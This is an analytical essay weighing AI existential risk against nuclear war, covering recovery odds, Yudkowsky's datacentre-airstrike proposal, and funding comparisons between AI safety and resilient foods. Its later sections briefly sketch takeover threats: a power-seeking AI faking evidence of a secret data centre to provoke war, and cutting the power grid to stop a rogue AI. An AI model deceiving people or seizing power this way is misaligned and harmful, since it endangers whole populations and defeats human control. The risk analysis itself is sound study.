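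The value of *r* can decide the order when its range is wide. If *r* lies between 70% and 97%, the chance of failing to recover lies between 3% and 30%, a tenfold range. The tournament's medians for a nuclear catastrophe, 4% and 8%, differ by only a factor of two. Multiplying the two low figures, and then the two high ones, gives an expected loss from nuclear war between 0.12% and 2.4% by 2100, before counting any lasting damage.

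The evidence about recovery therefore determines which risk ranks first only if AI's chance of causing a permanent loss this century is between 0.12% and 2.4%. Above that range, AI ranks first for every plausible *r*, and below it, nuclear war does. Lasting damage of 5% would raise the limits to about 0.3% and 2.7%.

The AI estimates extend far above and below that band. Those from the tournament's AI experts (3%), Ord (10%) and Christiano are all above it. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* cites another estimate above the band, from a survey in which 738 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Thorstad's 2021 estimate of the risk from AI by 2070, 0.00002%, is far below the band. For all of these estimates, the dispute over how well people recover from disasters changes the size of the gap between AI risk and nuclear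 risk, but not which is larger.

The 2022 superforecasters' estimates fall inside the band. They gave 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction from AI, which puts the break-even *r* at 90.5%, close to the middle of informed opinion about recovery. If AI progress were faster, they put extinction from AI at 1%, which lowers the break-even to 75%. Counting takeovers that leave survivors without power would lower it further. In 2022, a person with moderate views about AI could reasonably have changed the order after studying the evidence on coal, seeds and surviving libraries. Doing so today requires either an unusually low estimate of the risk from AI or an unusually bleak view of what survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild.

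## Should the ranking decide which risks are run and what is funded?

Even if AI is the larger risk, it may be wrong to risk a nuclear war to reduce it, or to give the next dollar to AI safety. The ranking compares the total size of the two risks, but the right decision depends on how much each risk would change, and a very large risk may be very hard to change.

### Would it be worth risking a nuclear war to stop AI?

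Yudkowsky's article appeared in *TIME* in March 2023, just after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs because he believed a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. Governments would track every advanced chip and cap the computing power anyone could use to train AI, then lower the cap over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a large computer cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

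Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* interpreted this as a call for the allies to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that refused to stop. In notes added to a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky denied this and said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He also wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, since he thinks both world wars began partly because it was unclear what would make countries fight.

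Yudkowsky's later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, emphasises law more. It proposes that governments gather the chips that large AI systems need into a few data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He admits that this relies on force, but wants that force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

Vice argued that an airstrike by China or the United States on the other's data centres "would start a war, full stop". Yudkowsky's precedent, Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, did not start a war, but it is weak evidence against Vice's claim because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and some historians think the raid pushed it into a larger, secret programme. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that the raid was unlawful and that they knew of no treaty allowing force against a country that hasn't signed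 it and hasn't attacked first.

In closer precedents from 2025, Ukraine destroyed bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, without anyone using a nuclear weapon. So a strike on a nuclear power doesn't always lead to nuclear war. But a handful of cases can't show that the risk is small, and none involved the United States and China.

A threat might also fail to reduce the danger from AI. If China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closed OpenAI within six months, the American government would almost certainly refuse, and it might move its data centres underground and speed up the work. Yudkowsky could reply that he wants the threat to come from a broad alliance, which would carry more weight than a single rival. But an alliance that broad could first try sanctions or cut off the supply of chips.

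### What the gamble would have to achieve

Leaving aside the people the war would kill, a policy that raises the risk of nuclear war protects the long-term future only if:

cut in AI's chance of causing a permanent loss > added chance of war × long-term loss from the war

The long-term loss from the war is (1 − *r*) + *r* × *d*, as in the ranking. If the chance of recovery (*r*) is 90% and the lasting damage after recovery (*d*) is 5%, the loss is 14.5%. Suppose the threat to bomb data centres adds five percentage points to the chance of a large nuclear war. To reduce the total expected long-term loss, the threat has to cut AI's chance of causing a permanent loss by more than 0.725 percentage points.

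Immediate deaths need a separate calculation. If the war killed five billion people, raising its probability by five percentage points would add 250 million expected deaths. A takeover that killed everyone would kill eight billion, so the threat would have to reduce the chance of such a takeover by more than 3.1 points to prevent more expected deaths than it caused. The table shows the reduction each of the two tests requires as a share of the AI risk, assuming every permanent takeover kills everyone.

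| AI's chance of causing a permanent loss without the threat | Share the threat must remove to protect the long-term future | Share it must remove to save more lives than it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.5% | more than all of it | more than all of it |

Yudkowsky's views put him near the top row, where even a small chance of success is enough. A person in the 5% row who gives nuclear war a 10% chance also ranks AI first, by more than 3 to 1, but should still reject a threat that would remove a tenth of the AI risk, because it fails both tests.

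The evidence about recovery substantially affects the first test but has no effect on the second. In the 5% row, the threat has to remove about 8% of the AI risk if *r* is 97%, and about 34% if *r* is 70%.

Even so, other inputs are probably harder to estimate than *r*. Nobody knows how much such a threat would raise the chance of war, how likely the war would be to escalate, or how soon the target could rebuild what it lost. If the threat mostly drove AI projects into hiding, it would make AI more dangerous, and no value of *r* could justify it. Neither test captures the moral objection that many of those who starved would live in countries that had neither built dangerous AI nor agreed to take the risk.

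### What the next dollar buys

Funders also have to ask how much a decision would change each risk, though they gamble with much less. A common assumption is that each doubling of the money spent on a problem removes about the same share of it. Then:

value of the next dollar ∝ size of the risk × share removed by each doubling ÷ money already committed

In the earlier example, AI's expected long-term loss is 4.5% and nuclear war's is 1%. Suppose that AI safety has $3 billion, preparation for nuclear winter has $100 million, and doubling either budget would reduce the corresponding loss by the same proportion. The next dollar would do almost seven times as much good if spent on preparing for nuclear winter, even though AI is the much larger risk.

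The ranking still helps decide how much to increase spending on nuclear winter. Under the same assumptions, the best split of the money matches the ratio of the risks, 4.5 to 1, so that spending should grow to about $670 million. The target would be $1.3 billion if *r* were 80% instead of 90%, and only $67 million if *r* were 99%, in which case the $100 million would already be too much.

### Mushrooms, seaweed and AI safety

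Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to make this comparison with real estimates in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, need little or no sunlight. Funding for these foods would pay for planning, research and trial production before any disaster.

They built two versions of the same model and ran each up to 32,000 times, drawing every uncertain input at random from a range. The inputs for one version came from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Anders Sandberg supplied those for the other.

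| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss which preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Share of long-term potential lost after a sudden 10% fall in food production | 13% | 0.03% |
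| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

For AI, both versions used a model that other researchers had developed. In that model, AI poses a roughly 5% risk to humanity's future over a century, and about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, and each extra researcher costs about $6 million over a career. Denkenberger and colleagues then asked how likely it was that a dollar spent on resilient foods would do more for the long-term future than a dollar added to $3 billion of AI safety work.

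| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 98% | 99% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

On average, the next dollar did about 400 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety in the survey version and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. For the 100-millionth dollar, those ratios fell to about six and four. The first dollars do so much good because people had spent less than $1 million on the problem, and even telling governments that such foods exist might save many lives. AI safety was then receiving about $10 million a year, with more than $1 billion pledged. All these figures date from 2022 or earlier, so anyone using the model today should replace them.

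### How far to trust the comparison

The survey is the weakest part. Denkenberger and colleagues sent it to 32 researchers and got eight replies. Two came from the study's authors, and four from affiliates of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods, ran the survey and employs Denkenberger. The questions were also worded as if ALLFED's work would have some benefit, since they asked what share of the damage it would prevent. The study acknowledges these possible biases.

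The historical record gives further reason to doubt the survey's answers. With no lasting damage, a 42% loss from nuclear war implies an *r* of only 58%, well below the range of 70% to 97% that the evidence seems to support. The 13% loss from a food shortfall is even harder to believe, because the survey's examples included an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, from which the world recovered within a few years. Yet the 13% figure affected the survey version's results more than any other input.

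Sandberg's version doesn't have that problem. A 7% loss implies an *r* of 93%, and the next dollar still almost certainly does more good in resilient foods. So the case for the first few million dollars depends mainly on how little anyone had spent, not on a bleak view of recovery.

The result for later spending is less secure. Denkenberger and colleagues found that AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only after they made three inputs pessimistic in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's. But they didn't vary the inputs for AI in the same way. Someone who puts AI's risk at 25% instead of 5% should value work on it five times as highly, which cancels most or all of the lead at the 100-millionth dollar. If doubling safety work would also prevent 30% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, the leads for the next dollar shrink from 400 and 100 times to eight and two times.

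The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked three specialists to assess the study. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, admired its ambition but thought it would be premature to move money away from AI based on this paper alone. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, since companies already have commercial reasons to develop some of these foods. Another evaluator, Anca Hanea, pointed out that nobody had tested whether a model with a different structure would give the same answer.

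The same four researchers had earlier compared AI safety with preparing for a world without electricity, in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). An extreme solar storm, a cyberattack or the electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions could cause such a loss. The preparations include shortwave radios, plans for farming without fuel or factory-made fertiliser, and ships converted to sail. The researchers again built two versions of the comparison. One relied partly on a poll of people at an effective altruism conference who had just heard a presentation on the subject, and the other was Sandberg's. Both gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on these preparations than on AI safety. For the 30-millionth dollar, confidence was 88% in the poll version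 and 50% in Sandberg's.

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, an early draft, also says that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. That is consistent with spending the next dollar on preparing for a loss of electricity. A funder with $10 million and a government with $10 billion could therefore agree on the ranking and sensibly spend their money on different risks.

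Governments already spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, so the subject as a whole is not neglected. The 2022 study compares AI safety only with preparing to feed the survivors, which raises *r* itself rather than lowering the chance of war. Preparation could even make war more likely if leaders became less afraid of it. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, gave fear of nuclear winter as one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. To allow for this, Denkenberger and colleagues reduced the benefit by an average of 4% in one version and 0.4% in the other. These small reductions seem reasonable because the plan would save few people in the countries under attack.

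The advice may not change much for people who count only those alive today. The 2022 study estimates that saving an expected life costs $16 to $12,000 through AI safety, and cites an estimate of 20 cents to $400 for doing so by preparing for a 10% food shortfall.

### When one risk feeds the other

Both studies treat the two catastrophes as if neither affected the other. In their response to The Unjournal, Denkenberger and his co-authors agreed that in reality the risks would affect each other in many ways. These effects can change which decisions the ranking supports.

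The most direct link between the two risks is fear of losing an AI race. If a country seemed about to build an AI that would give it a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack first. AI development would then account for some of the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the chance of war is 10%, with three percentage points of that coming from this fear, and the chance of recovery, *r*, is 90%, with no lasting damage. Calming the race would lower the risk of permanent loss from war by up to 0.3 percentage points, in addition to any reduction in the risk of an AI takeover.

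So a high ranking for AI supports agreements between rivals more than it supports one country racing to build a safe system first. Racing adds to the chance of war, and that added risk should be counted under the same condition as the threat to bomb data centres. Loud warnings about AI could also backfire by encouraging a race, because a government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world might speed up.

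A nuclear war would also change how and when people built AI. It could destroy the factories that make advanced chips, most of which are in Taiwan, and delay the technology by decades or centuries. Survivors might then build it more cautiously, or under harsher governments. Let *a* be AI's chance of causing a permanent loss if there is no war, and *a*′ the chance in a civilisation that has recovered from one. If no other danger matters, then:

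change in the chance of a good future = *r* × (1 − *a*′) − (1 − *a*)

| AI's chance of causing a permanent loss without a war | The same chance after a war and recovery | Change in the chance of a good future, with *r* at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | −7 points |
| 5% | 5% | −10 points |
| 5% | 20% | −23 points |
| 50% | 50% | −5 points |
| 50% | 25% | +18 points |

In most rows, what happens to AI after the war changes how bad the war is. In the last row the war seems to help, which is a good reason to distrust this kind of calculation when its inputs are guesses. That row assumes, without good evidence, that traumatised survivors would handle AI twice as safely as people do today, and it leaves out billions of deaths. Anyone who believes that delay would make AI so much safer has a strong reason to seek the delay by agreement.

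AI may also make nuclear war more likely even without a race. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to assess possible signs of a missile attack, according to figures that Denkenberger and colleagues cite. Software might sort real warnings from false ones better than people can, but it might also give a wrong answer with high confidence and leave people less time to catch the error. If AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, countries might fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack and keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. A power-seeking AI system could also provoke a war by faking evidence of a secret data centre, and a treaty enforced by airstrikes would make that easier.

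Some measures reduce both risks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control guards against software errors and denies an AI system one route to power. Limits on AI computing that rivals could verify would make an AI takeover less likely and give each side less reason to attack first. Direct communication lines between governments would help as much in a crisis over a data centre as in one over a missile.

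Preparing for life without electricity belongs on this list too. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's power supply to stop a rogue AI. Today that would probably cause mass starvation, so a government would hesitate even if it were losing control of the AI. With stored seed, working radios and a plan for farming by hand, it could shut off the power much sooner. The same preparations would help survivors of a nuclear war.
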